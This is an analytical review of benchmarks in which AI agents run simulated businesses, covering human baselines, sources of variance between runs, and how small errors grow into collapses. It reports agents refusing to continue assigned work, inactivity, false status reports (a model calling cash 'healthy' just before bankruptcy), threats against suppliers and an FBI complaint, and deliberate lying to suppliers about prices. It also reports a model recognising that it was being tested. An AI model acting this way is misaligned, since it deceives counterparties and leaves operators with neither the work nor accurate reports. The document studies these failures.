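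The two people therefore survived with very different plans. The coefficient of variation of their scores is 0.19, but two results are too few for a reliable estimate. The variation also combines differences in skill and luck, because the scores come from two people rather than one person playing twice.

The next table compares the people with the models. A failed run scores zero, so dividing a model's mean score by its survival rate gives the average score of its surviving runs.

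| | Runs that survived | Mean score ($ million) | Mean score of surviving runs ($ million) | Mean capital raised ($ million) | Share of actions spent closing the books |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two professionals | 100% | 152.2 | 152 | 207.1 | 94.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 78.8 | 99 | 92.4 | 28.1% |
| GLM-5 | 20% | 29.2 | 146 | 73.0 | 9.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 26.1 | 52 | 61.9 | 10.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20% | 20.0 | 100 | 31.3 | 26.4% |
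| Llama-3-8B | 20% | 16.1 | 81 | 26.7 | 17.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20% | 16.0 | 80 | 25.9 | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 and four others | 0% | 0.0 | none survived | 0.0 to 11.4 | 0.6% to 20.1% |

GLM-5 scored about $146 million in one run, more than the lower of the two scores set by experienced professionals, but went bankrupt in its other four. Its average was therefore less than a fifth of the professionals' score.

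Han and colleagues report that 16% of model runs survived. The last row of their table gives an average survival rate of 26%, but this includes the human row. The individual rows add up to nine surviving runs, four of them by Qwen3.5-9B, which did far better than the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 50% survival rate is impossible with five runs, but its figures are consistent with two runs.

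The professionals closed the books in almost every month, and each asked for money only four or five times on average. They raised most of it early and built up more than $150 million in cash during the first 20 months, well before conditions worsened. GPT-5.4 passed in 99% of months. In one run it correctly noted at the start that new loans used up cash before any interest came in, but then relied on a forecast that showed cash rising. Near the end it stopped checking and described cash as "healthy at $6.3M" when the company had $0.55 million left. The company ran out of money the next month.

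The comparison was uneven in two ways. The two professionals have the same stated experience as the two experts who had checked the simulator's accounts for realism, so they may well be the same people. If so, they had probably already seen complete runs of the game, whose economy always follows the same path. The models lost their conversation history every month and had to rely on a notepad that automatically showed them only its five latest entries.

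The score also counts cash from investors and lenders the same as cash earned, and it does not subtract unpaid debt. On average, the professionals' companies ended with $136.7 million in cash after raising $207.1 million. Revenue contributed only about $16 million of their $152.2 million score, even though the formula multiplies revenue by five. EnterpriseArena is therefore a better test of staying solvent and raising money than of running a profitable business. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are older than those in MerchantBench.

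### The $63,000 estimate for Vending-Bench 2

Vending-Bench 2 has no human baseline. Andon Labs instead estimated that a good strategy might earn $206 a day for 302 days, or roughly $63,000 in a year. This figure does not come from a run by a person, so it is wrong to quote it as the human score.

Andon Labs assumes that a good player would sell the most profitable product that models had found in early runs, persuade suppliers to halve their prices, and use about 60 days of sales data to work out how best to stock the machine. The estimate treats 63 days of the year as learning time with no profit. A profit of $206 a day over the other 302 days gives $62,212, and adding the opening $500 brings the total to $62,712.

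The first Vending-Bench participant missed the weekly pattern in sales over 67 simulated days, which gives little support for the last assumption. Someone with a spreadsheet and more than five hours might do much better, but nobody has shown that 60 days of data are enough.

Halving supplier prices is also uncertain. Andon Labs reports that the most successful models either negotiate persistently or find better suppliers, so large savings are possible. But even honest suppliers bargain hard, so a 50% discount on every order for 302 days is a strong assumption.

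A machine filled with one profitable item might not earn that item's profit in every slot, because customers in the original simulation bought more when the machine offered a good variety. The daily figure also makes little allowance for late deliveries, refunds or failed suppliers.

The table shows how much such setbacks could matter. The figure for the missing discount is based on the can of cola from the earlier example, which sold for $2.40 and cost $1.00. A discount that halves the cost raises the profit on each can from $1.40 to $1.90, so losing it cuts profit by about 26%. The real proportions would depend on the product.

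| Change to the estimate | Balance after one year |
|---|---|
| None | $62,700 |
| Suppliers give no discount | $46,300 |
| Learning takes 120 days instead of 63 | $51,000 |
| The machine is empty on one selling day in ten | $56,500 |
| All of these together | $34,000 |

The $63,000 estimate could also be too low. Andon Labs considers its choices of product and discount cautious, since an agent could sell more valuable goods or bargain harder.

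Even the $34,000 in the last row is more than twice GPT-6 Astra's leading average of about $15,500. That model gained about $41 a day, a fifth of the estimate's $206. The calculation is reasonable evidence that models had room to improve, but it provides no evidence about what an ordinary person would earn, how much people's results would differ, or how often they would fail.

A real human baseline would be feasible. At the first participant's pace, a simulated year would take about 27 hours, and the people in MerchantBench completed a year in five days.

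### Management games with larger groups of people

Business schools have long used simulated companies for teaching, so researchers can sometimes compare models with far more people. These games are shorter than Vending-Bench and give the player fewer decisions, but they provide better evidence of how much people differ.

In 2024, a Cambridge-based team compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with 344 students and bank managers in a simulation of the US car industry. Heise's *AI as boss* explains that players set their company's strategy each year, trying to raise its market value and avoid dismissal by a virtual board for as long as possible. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that the model did better than the people on profitability and market share but coped badly with unpredictable shocks. Although GPT-4o did better on most measures, the board dismissed it sooner than it did the students, according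 to the researchers quoted in Mwanaspoti's *Can generative AI replace your CEO?* The model struggled with events such as the market collapse during the Covid-19 pandemic.

*How Well Can AI Do Strategy?* (Allen and McDonald, 2026) compares 34 models with 249 business students in a game called Back Bay Battery. The player manages a battery maker for eight simulated years. An established technology brings in about 80% of revenue at first but will decline, while a newer one needs years of investment before it pays off. The player loses the job if sales fall 50% short of forecast in any year, if they miss forecasts by a smaller margin for several years, or if the company loses money three years in a row.

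Allen and McDonald changed the names in the game before giving it to the models, because most of the models they checked could describe the original and how to win it. Their overall score gave equal weight to total profit, total revenue, and final-year revenue from the new technology. Several models from late 2024 and early 2025 beat the student average, led by OpenAI's o3-mini. The later models GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 scored below it.

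Early dismissal was part of the reason, but GPT-5 still neglected the new technology in an easier version of the game without dismissals. It did relatively well on total profit, the part of the score closest to a final bank balance. How it compares with the students therefore depends partly on how much weight the score gives to future growth.

The students' results varied widely. Their average total profit was $62.1 million, with a standard error of $5.1 million. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of results, so with 249 results the standard deviation was about $80 million, which is larger than the average. Total revenue varied less, with a standard deviation of about 32% of its average.

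The student figures are a reason not to assume that people produce steady results in business simulations, as Backlund and Petersson expected them to in Vending-Bench, but they don't refute that expectation. The figures come from 249 people who each played once, whereas a model's variance comes from the same model playing repeatedly. A student who played repeatedly might get similar results every time, or might improve quickly with practice. Allen and McDonald counted only first attempts, to keep practice from helping the students. They also caution that the students played at home, after a course on the kind of problem the game poses, and that some in the later classes may have used AI despite instructions not to.

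Supply-chain games allow a closer look at bad runs. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s in which four players act as a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, every player decides how much to order from the next one up the chain. Players pay for unsold stock and unfilled orders, and the aim is to keep the total cost low. Shipments typically take two weeks, and players often order too much because they forget what is already on the way.

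The researchers had results from more than 100 Georgia Tech students and ran each model 30 times over 25 simulated weeks, with the same customer demand every time.

| | Mean total cost | Cost of the worst run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 |

Long and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini's average cost was 33% lower than that of the student teams and Qwen-3 4B's was 77% lower. Those percentages imply different student averages, about 5,900 and 6,900. GPT-5 mini's worst run cost more than either figure, so a model that usually beat the students could also do much worse than a typical student team. Even Qwen-3 4B's worst run cost less than half the student average, and training on simulated supply chains lowered its costs and made them vary less between runs.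 A large gap between the average and the worst run is therefore common but not inevitable, at least in a game where each player makes one decision a week.

In *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), which studies a similar supply chain, orders from teams of models varied much less than those in earlier studies of people. This comparison covers swings in orders, not differences in final results between runs.

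More direct comparisons may come from *MANGO Arena* (2026), which turns a classroom game about managing factories into a test for language-model agents. Student teams are playing with the same rules and cards, but their results are not yet available.

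## How a small error becomes a collapse

In the first Vending-Bench, the most common failure began with a mistake about delivery times. After placing an order, an agent received a confirmation e-mail with the expected delivery date. On the morning of that day, the agent assumed the goods were already in its storeroom, although the program could deliver them later in the day. It told its sub-agent to load the machine, and the sub-agent reported an error because there was nothing to load.

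This mistake should have cost a day's sales at most. The agent only had to wait for the e-mail announcing the delivery, or check the storeroom again later. But Backlund and Petersson found that models tended to treat the error as a fault that somebody had to fix. The models looked for a solution and rarely resumed selling snacks.

### From a missing delivery to the FBI

In Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, the agent made two mistakes. It assumed that its goods had arrived when they hadn't, which led to an error it couldn't explain. It also misread the bankruptcy rule, thinking the run would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition is ten consecutive days of unpaid fees. The agent had more than $470 left and was months away from missing a payment.

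By message 190 of 1,076, the agent was searching the web for ways to reach a chief executive in an emergency. It was also looking for a way to contact the vending machine's support team, which does not exist in the simulation. Three messages later, it wrote to an "Executive Team" about the business's imminent failure. At message 245, it announced that it was closing down, less than 24 hours before the failure it had predicted.

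Announcing a closure has no effect in Vending-Bench, so the program kept charging the $2 daily fee. The agent treated the business as closed and the charges as theft. It complained about unauthorized fees and then, at message 359, reported an "automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. When the program sent its standard reminder to continue the mission, the agent refused, replying that the business was dead and that any further message would get the same answer. Some later replies imitated entries in a federal crime database, and one declared, citing the laws of physics, that the business did not exist. The last message is empty. The paper doesn't explain why the run stopped there, well short of the 2,000-message cap.

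Up to the FBI report, most of these steps make sense if you accept the agent's assumptions. Somebody who had closed a business and still saw money leaving its account might well complain to the authorities. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes ways to measure how reliable agents are on long tasks, uses "meltdown" to mean a shift from coherent but incorrect behavior to incoherent looping, self-contradiction and invented tool results. By that definition, Sonnet did the damage while it was still coherent, and its meltdown began around the time of its refusals, well over a hundred messages after it had closed the business.

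*Beyond pass@1* detects meltdowns by measuring the entropy of an agent's recent tool calls, or how varied and unpredictable they are. This method might catch an agent early if it starts using its tools erratically. But it could miss an agent that acts methodically on a false assumption, and it would have no calls to measure once an agent stops using tools.

### Other runs that went the same way

Sonnet's second-shortest run also failed because the agent had not understood how to stock the machine. It blamed the poor sales on the location, looked into permits for a new site, tried to get a tax number and set up meetings with vendors about other locations.

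In o3-mini's worst run, the agent also mistook goods in transit for goods delivered and tried to find someone who could resolve the problem. Later it began writing its tool calls as ordinary sentences. It repeatedly wrote that it was advancing to the next day, but the simulation did not advance without a real tool call. This continued for about 1,300 messages, until the run reached its cap with a net worth of $369.05.

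Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up after a similar misunderstanding. Late in the run, it wrote that it was down to its last few dollars, although it still had about half of its starting $500.

One Claude 3.5 Haiku run went wrong because the agent checked its storeroom only once, before the goods arrived. It concluded that the supplier had taken $272.50 and sent nothing. It e-mailed the supplier every day, at first threatening legal action in 30 days and eventually in one second. After 77 days of fees, long after the supplier had delivered the goods, it demanded $30,926.50, almost all for the destruction of the business. It also told its sub-agent to prepare a "thermonuclear" filing for the small claims court. By the agent's own figures, it had $227.50 left after the order, enough for 113 days of fees. Backlund and Petersson report that the fees were draining its funds as the simulation ended.

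A few runs recovered. A Gemini 2.0 Flash agent declared its business a failure at message 245 and was still giving useless replies more than 700 messages later, when it begged for something to do and offered to search for cat videos. It then started to narrate its situation as a story, in which the agent listlessly opened its inbox and noticed that an e-mail it had seen before was more recent than the failed attempt to load the machine. The goods must have arrived since then, so the agent asked its sub-agent to try again and made some sales. The useless replies had used hundreds of messages but probably little money.

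Haiku could have corrected its mistake with information in its storeroom, and Gemini 2.0 Flash with information in its inbox, but only Gemini checked again and recovered. One recovery doesn't prove that a second look would have saved the other runs, but it fits Backlund and Petersson's argument that a person would have solved the problem by checking later.

### Whether a full memory caused the failures

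Language models often do worse when they have more text to read, so Backlund and Petersson considered whether this explained the collapses. The text an agent reads stops growing once it reaches the 30,000-token limit, so if growing length alone caused the collapses, agents should fail before that point. The table shows the simulated day on which each model reached the limit and the day its sales stopped, averaged over its runs.

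| | Day memory filled | Day sales stopped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

The correlation between the two columns of days is 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing input length can't be the only cause of the decline.

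The correlation of 0.167 across all nine models is weak support for this. It depends almost entirely on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose published results probably describe a single run. Among the other eight models, the correlation is 0.81. Even with all nine, the result is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.75.

The higher figure doesn't show that full memories cause collapses. A model that sends few messages a day will tend to fill its memory and collapse on later simulated days, even if the two are unrelated. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need the figures for individual runs, preferably counted in messages rather than days.

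The differences in the last column are more informative. Sonnet and o3-mini kept selling for weeks after their transcripts stopped growing, and Haiku stopped long before its transcript was full. Growing length alone explains neither pattern. But once its memory is full, an agent starts to lose its earliest messages, which may include supplier addresses or what it has learned about its customers. Seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point, five of them within about two weeks. The paper's abstract suggests that the breakdowns "do not stem from memory limits", but this comparison is not enough to show that.

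Sonnet's shortest run is better evidence for the paper's claim. The crisis was well under way by message 190, and the agent could have avoided the mistake behind it without recalling anything from much earlier in the run. It only had to remember that an expected delivery is different from a completed one.

Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with memory limits of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. Agents with larger memories did worse, and all three groups used their note-taking tools about equally. This suggests that longer input does some harm, even if it doesn't explain everything.

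But five runs for each setting are too few to establish even that. With the standard 30,000 tokens, GPT-4o mini gained money in only two of its five runs. If its real chance of success were 40% at every memory size, a set of five runs would contain one success or none about 34% of the time, and three or more about 32% of the time. Chance could therefore easily produce differences between the three averages. The result is also weak evidence about stronger models. Agents in Vending-Bench 2 have more memory than the largest setting in this test allowed, and the best of them trade successfully for a full year.

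The test without a daily fee has similar limits. GPT-4o mini sold no more without the fee, so pressure on its cash can't have been the only thing holding it back. Backlund and Petersson suggest that the fee had kept the agent working, but GPT-4o mini also stopped operating at around day 100 with the normal fee. We can learn less about the model's behavior from the higher fee of $5, because it would use up the opening $500 in 100 days even if the agent bought nothing.

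The transcripts are stronger evidence than the experiments because they show directly that agents misjudged the state of their business and then acted on the misjudgment. But they don't show why the models made that mistake in only some runs.

### Quieter failures in 2026

Some agents in the first Vending-Bench failed simply by doing too little. o3-mini spent long periods mostly waiting for the next day, and its net worth fell from around day 150. All the models used their tools much less after about day 120. Similar behavior explains much of the models' poor performance in MerchantBench, a simulated online store where three people earned far more than any model.

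Shi, Tao and colleagues found that some agents gradually stopped managing their stores. In the minimal ReAct framework, Qwen3.7-Max was active in 68% of its 12-hour periods in one quarter of the year, but this later fell to 23%. In the Hermes framework, its activity fell from 62% to 37%. In ReAct, checks for supplier problems also grew from 14% to 34% of its remaining tool calls. The agent mostly reacted to events and seldom looked for new products or changed prices on its own initiative.

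A neglected store in MerchantBench doesn't fail at once. It pays no daily fee, and the program fills its orders automatically. From the 14th day after a product goes on sale, its exposure declines only slowly:

exposure = 0.10 + 0.90 × e^(−0.0092 × (age in days − 14))

A product therefore still has 51% of its full exposure after 100 days and 30% after 180. An agent that has stopped working can keep receiving orders for months, so nothing forces it to notice the problem.

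On day 104, one Kimi K2.6 agent decided that its store could not recover and gave up, although it still had useful actions available. It did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods. This resembles Sonnet's decision to close its vending business, but the Kimi agent returned to work in about a third of those periods.

A Claude Opus 4.8 agent kept working but adopted a harmful policy. It concluded that removing weak products would shift customers to the remaining ones, but in MerchantBench each product attracts its own orders, whatever else the store sells. The agent cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322, even though its instructions included the warning "Empty shelf slots reduce product exposure."

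Shi, Tao and colleagues traced this policy through the agent's memory. In Hermes, Opus 4.8 used its notes extensively, recording dated hypotheses and marking them as validated or rejected. Such records evidently don't help if the agent never tests a hypothesis properly. The agent may have mistaken the policy for a success by watching average sales per product, which rise when the worst sellers are removed even while total sales fall.

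Qwen3.7-Max made a simpler mistake in one of its Hermes runs. On day 282, it misremembered day 285 as the end of the simulation and stopped filling empty slots, with 83 days to go. It corrected itself only after day 285 had passed. The Opus agent, by contrast, could not have learned from any single event that it had too few products.

An error much like the delivery errors of 2025 occurred in AutoVend, the simulation with 20 vending machines. On day 170 of one run, a Kimi K3 agent tried to restock machines at seven sites while an order was still on its way. It had seen that the warehouse held 4,701 items in total but hadn't checked whether they included the right products. The program rejected all 49 of its requests. The agent then ended the day and waited for the delivery, which is what Backlund and Petersson had said a person would do.

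Shi, Li and colleagues also describe a Kimi run in which the agent bought the same bundle of 21 products six times in 33 days. It ordered 80 more units of one product that had not sold during that time, although the warehouse already held 2,158. They caution that such cases illustrate what can go wrong, not how often it does. *AhaBench* (2026), which tests whether agents learn reusable lessons from experience, lists "persistent waiting" among the failures in a vending simulation and describes the result as declining activity and earnings later in the run.

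### Bankruptcy, inactivity and false beliefs

Researchers have used words such as "failure" and "meltdown" for several different things. The table separates three outcomes, using runs from the different benchmarks.

| | What happens | Effect on the score | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy | The benchmark ends the run for lack of money | Zero in EnterpriseArena; in the first Vending-Bench, unsold stock still counts | GPT-5.4 in EnterpriseArena, which overestimated its cash until the company ran out |
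| Inactivity with money left | The agent stops managing a business that could continue | Close to the opening balance, or higher if earlier work still brings in sales | Claude 3.5 Sonnet after its closure notice; o3-mini typing out tool calls; Kimi K2.6 for most of the time after day 104 |
| Continued operation under a false belief | The agent keeps working, but on a mistaken view of the business | Anything from a small loss of profit to no sales at all | Claude 3.5 Haiku pursuing its supplier; Claude Opus 4.8 removing products; Qwen3.7-Max with the wrong end date |

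A false belief about a delivery can lead to other failures. Sonnet's ended in inactivity, and Haiku's left it with little cash and a storeroom full of goods. The benchmark's rules also affect how a run ends. In the first Vending-Bench, an agent that used every turn to skip to the next day would eventually go bankrupt, but one that stopped calling tools would keep its remaining money.

Bankruptcy is the easiest of the three to count because the program records it. But a count of bankruptcies would miss the worst runs of Sonnet and o3-mini, since both agents still had hundreds of dollars. Inactivity shows up in records of tool use, as it did in MerchantBench. To find a false belief, somebody usually has to read what the agent wrote and compare it with the true state of the business.

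Not every false belief leads to a collapse. Qwen3.7-Max lost some sales because it had the wrong end date, but it kept running its store. The Opus 4.8 agent is harder to classify, because its store was still open and solvent, but 47 of its 50 slots were empty.

### Whether agents still break down dramatically

A newer model than those in the first paper also failed dramatically, in a real vending business that Andon Labs described in August 2025. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 acted as chief executive over two other agents. Customers were asking for refunds, and Andon Labs' staff, who handled these by hand, were slow to respond. After about half an hour, the agent was writing about a "nuclear" payment crisis and the end of its "empire", and it created many practically meaningless notes and tasks in the same style. The right response to the delay was to wait, as it was with the missing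 deliveries.

Andon Labs observed that such language tended to escalate as agents exchanged messages with themselves and one another. In extreme cases, the agents stopped using their tools efficiently. This suggests one way a small problem can grow, since the model reads each alarmed message before it writes the next one. Andon Labs did not test this explanation, for example by removing the alarmed messages and rerunning the agent.

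Later accounts of the strongest models describe different problems. On the Vending-Bench 2 leaderboard page, Andon Labs reports that the best models use their tools at a steady rate all year and show no signs of deterioration. Better tools for notes and reminders may have contributed to this.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers 18 solo runs, six by each model. Its examples of bad behavior concern deception, such as lying to suppliers and keeping goods without paying for them. On day 200 of one run, Claude Opus 5.5 took the prices it had paid, reduced them all by about a fifth and told a new supplier that these were its previous distributor's prices. An agent that had lost track of its business could hardly have told this lie.

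These agents still make small factual errors. Andon Labs notes that models misremember prices "all the time", so it counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in front of the model or its reasoning shows it made the number up. The errors apparently no longer grow into imagined crises as they did in 2025, at least in the strongest models. The evidence is indirect, because the post was about misconduct and didn't count breakdowns. Weaker results also continued for some time. Grok 4.3, an earlier xAI model, averaged only $35 after starting each run with $500, but an average doesn't show whether its agents panicked, stopped working or simply traded badly.

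Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, recognized that it was in a test and remembered details from the Vending-Bench paper, according to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on a post by Andon Labs. It suspected a trap when a supplier went out of business or a customer complained. It also placed orders too small to get wholesale prices and bargained weakly, and it came twelfth. Fable was right about being in a simulation, and some of the simulated suppliers do try to cheat. An agent can therefore trade poorly even with a largely correct view of its situation, although the report doesn't establish that Fable's suspicion caused its small orders or weak bargaining.

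Agents have also recently shown low activity outside simulations. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three current models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89 per business. It sold nothing and spent only $65 per business on advertising. An agent that spent nothing would presumably have ranked higher. The test was too short to show whether Astra's businesses would have become more active later, and low spending may have been sensible when the other models' businesses were losing more.

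## Where the differences between runs come from

A model that ruins one run by misreading a delivery date may handle the same situation well in the next. Runs can differ because the agent's output is partly random, because demand and events in the simulation are random, and because another language model plays the suppliers. Early luck can widen these differences, since a business with little cash can't buy much stock. The more of the spread that comes from the agent's choices rather than the simulation, the more a terrible worst run reveals about what the model sometimes does.

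### How two runs drift apart

A language model writes one token at a time, and the software usually draws each token at random according to probabilities the model gives to every possible next token. One different word early in a run can lead to a different e-mail, then a different supplier and different stock. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), which analyzed 60,000 attempts at programming tasks, found that attempts often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Results varied even at a temperature of zero, the setting at which the software should always pick the most likely token.

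*SaaS-Bench* (2026) tests agents on online business software and resets the software to the same state before every attempt. On an expense reimbursement task, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one attempt and 0.10 in another. Not every such difference reflects the agent's judgment. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) also lists causes such as time-outs and the rules for retrying a failed request.

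The simulated market also adds randomness. For example, Backlund and Petersson add noise to each day's sales. MerchantBench, the online store simulation, randomly determines the number of orders each hour, when a supplier changes its price, and whether a customer is satisfied, returns the goods or leaves a bad review. Most of this randomness evens out over thousands of orders, but it can matter a great deal in the first weeks.

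The store rating in MerchantBench is a good example. A new store starts at 4.0, and this opening rating carries as much weight as 20 ordinary orders. A bad review has a score of 1.0 and the weight of two orders. If it is the store's first result, the rating falls to 3.73:

(20 × 4.0 + 2 × 1.0) ÷ 22 = 3.73

A store whose rating falls below 3.8 loses 20% of its normal traffic. If a bad review came after 100 recent successful orders, which score 4.5 each, the rating would stay near 4.4 and the store would lose no traffic. In one run, an early bad review cut Qwen3.7-Max's rating to three stars, and it responded by changing the prices of 40 listings, which was most of the store.

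A shortage of cash can make early differences last. Suppose two identical businesses have $2,000 and $1,600 after a few weeks because one was luckier with its first customers. Both put all their cash into stock and grow by 10% a month. A year later they have about $6,280 and $5,020. The gap in dollars has roughly tripled, but the richer business is still ahead by 25%, so growing at the same rate raises the standard deviation and leaves the coefficient of variation unchanged.

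Fixed costs, such as the daily fee in Vending-Bench, also widen the relative gap. If each business also pays $100 a month, they end the year with about $4,140 and $2,880, and the lead grows to 44%. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated startup in which a growing payroll makes early mistakes compound in a similar way. The gap can't widen forever, because a vending machine has limited slots and a town has limited customers.

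The benchmarks differ in which of these sources they include.

| | Vending-Bench | MerchantBench | AutoVend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices by the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random demand | Yes | Yes | Yes, from one fixed seed |
| Suppliers played by a language model | Yes | No | No |
| Cash limits what the agent can buy | Yes | Yes | No, cash can go below zero |

### Splitting the variance

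To separate the agent's choices from the luck of the market, researchers can run an agent several times in each of several worlds. A world here means one set of random draws, fixed by its seed. The total variance then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | W)] + Var(E[Y | W])

Y is a run's final score and W is the world in which it took place. The left side is the variance of all the runs together, and the right side is the sum of two terms. The first is the average variance within a world, found by calculating the variance of the runs in each world and averaging over the worlds. The second is the variance between worlds, which is the variance of the worlds' average scores.

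Suppose an agent scores $1,000 and $1,400 in one world, and $2,000 and $2,400 in another. Each score is $200 from its own world's average, so the variance within worlds is 200², or 40,000. The two averages, $1,200 and $2,200, are each $500 from the overall mean, so the variance between worlds is 500², or 250,000. The two variances add up to 290,000, the total variance of the four scores. For simplicity, the example treats these four runs as the only possible ones and so divides by four rather than three. The choice of world accounts for 86% of the variance, so this agent's results depend mostly on luck in which world it gets.

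Three runs in one world measure only the variance within that world. One run in each of three worlds estimates the total variance but can't separate differences between worlds from differences in the agent's behavior. YC-Bench tests each model on three seeds, for example, so it would need repeated runs on each seed to show how much of the spread comes from the agent.

*CEO Arena* (Yan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) had eight agents run rival companies in one market for 500 simulated days. The researchers tested every line-up of agents on three seeds, each producing a different world, and then repeated one seed twice. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol made money on average in all three rounds on the repeated seed, but some agents swapped ranks between rounds. Qwen 3.8 Max averaged a small gain of about $8,000 in the main test, but its average switched between profit and loss across the repeats. The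 rivals were language models too, so an agent's result also depended on its competitors' random choices.

The same formula can split variance by configuration instead of by world. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) compared agents that differed in their model, budget and information about the task. Among genuine attempts, differences between configurations accounted for 46.1% of the variance in scores. The other 53.9% came from differences between repeated runs of the same configuration.

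### Three runs in one AutoVend world

AutoVend comes closest to isolating the effect of the agent's own choices. Its suppliers don't negotiate, and an agent that runs out of cash can keep buying on interest-free credit, so neither language-model suppliers nor cash shortages can explain why its runs differ.

The 20 machines stand in factories, on campuses, and in housing, commercial and office buildings. The agent chooses from 1,372 products, and its orders take about three days to reach a shared warehouse. Each visit to restock a machine costs 35 yuan. Shi, Li and colleagues based demand on six months of real sales from 99 machines. They ran five models three times each, always with the same seed.

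The researchers also wrote a rule-based program that makes no random choices. It sets stock targets from the last 30 days of sales, restocks each site weekly and adjusts prices through small trials. They ran it once on each of three seeds, so its results show how much a fixed policy gains or loses when the simulated world changes.

| | Mean final net assets (thousand yuan) | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Coefficient without the starting 40,000 yuan |
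|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309.4 | 34.1 | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Rule-based program (three worlds) | 208.7 | 2.3 | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148.4 | 16.7 | 11.3% | 15.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 133.9 | 27.2 | 20.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103.0 | 11.3 | 11.0% | 18.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 91.5 | 41.8 | 45.6% | 81.0% |

GPT-6.1 Sol beat the program in all three runs, and its mean and standard deviation imply that even its lowest result was above 260,000 yuan. None of the 12 runs by the other four models reached the program's result. All 15 runs ended with more than the starting 40,000 yuan, so the differences don't come from a few failed businesses pulling the averages down.

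Demand in AutoVend is very noisy, but most of the noise averages out over a run. The simulator multiplies each machine's expected daily sales by a random factor with a standard deviation of about 60%. A run has 20 machines and lasts 180 days, which makes 3,600 machine-days. Averaging that many independent draws divides the standard deviation by 60, the square root of 3,600, and leaves about 1%, close to the 1.1% by which the program's results varied. The estimate is rough, because good days tend to follow good days and a machine can't sell more than it holds.

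Luck with customers can therefore explain a spread of about 1% for an agent that sticks to sensible rules. The models varied by 11% to 46% within a single world. Sonnet had the smallest standard deviation of the five in yuan, and it was still five times the program's. If a change of world moved a model's average by as many yuan as it moved the program's, it would account for less than 4% of that model's total variance. Most of the spread thus seems to come from the models' decisions.

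The separation isn't perfect, because a fixed seed doesn't give every run the same sales. The number of customers who buy something depends on the machine's products and their prices. If an agent stocks a machine differently on day 5, the random draws produce different sales, which may change the agent's later orders. Shi, Li and colleagues therefore attribute the spread to the agents' decisions "and the demand draws they induce".

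A model may also react more strongly to luck than the program does. The program bases its orders on 30 days of sales, so one unusually good day barely changes them. A model might mistake the same day for a trend and fill the warehouse with one product, turning a small difference in luck into a large difference between runs. To see how common this is, researchers would need to run the models several times in several AutoVend worlds.

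How a simulator generates random numbers also affects how runs differ. If all its parts draw from one sequence, a single extra draw shifts every later one, so a trivial action can change the weather or the next customer. *CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026), which simulates a software startup, avoids this by giving each part its own generator. For instance, an agent that pays for market research always discovers new customer groups in the same order, whatever else it has done.

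CEO-Bench runs differed widely even with the same seed. GPT-5.6 Sol started three such runs with $1 million. It finished one with $11.3 million and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. Luck may have played some part because sales depend on the agent's choices, but all three runs began in the same world.

### Consistently poor results

Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had the same coefficient of variation in AutoVend, 11.0%, but Sonnet did consistently poorly, finishing with a third of Sol's assets and about half of the program's.

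Sonnet wasted 0.16% of its stock, the least of any model, and its prices were the closest to the most profitable ones for the goods it had on sale. But on average its machines were only 32% full, and on about a quarter of site-days a machine was completely empty. Sonnet often had suitable products in the warehouse and didn't send anyone to load them.

Low stock hurts sales in AutoVend because empty slots sell nothing and customers are less drawn to a machine that looks bare. Each product's appeal is proportional to the square root of how full the machine is, so when the machine is 32% full, every product has about 57% of its full appeal. Sonnet also had the worst product selection of the five models. Its low waste probably came partly from buying and displaying so little.

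GPT-6.1 Sol did almost the opposite. It kept its machines 89% full and chose its products well, but it set prices much further from the most profitable level than any other model. Its better product selection and fuller machines evidently more than made up for its pricing. It also made nearly four times as many tool calls as Sonnet.

Subtracting the starting 40,000 yuan from final assets raises Sonnet's coefficient of variation to 18.0% but Sol's only to 12.7%, so Sonnet's profits varied more between runs, relative to their average, than its final assets did.

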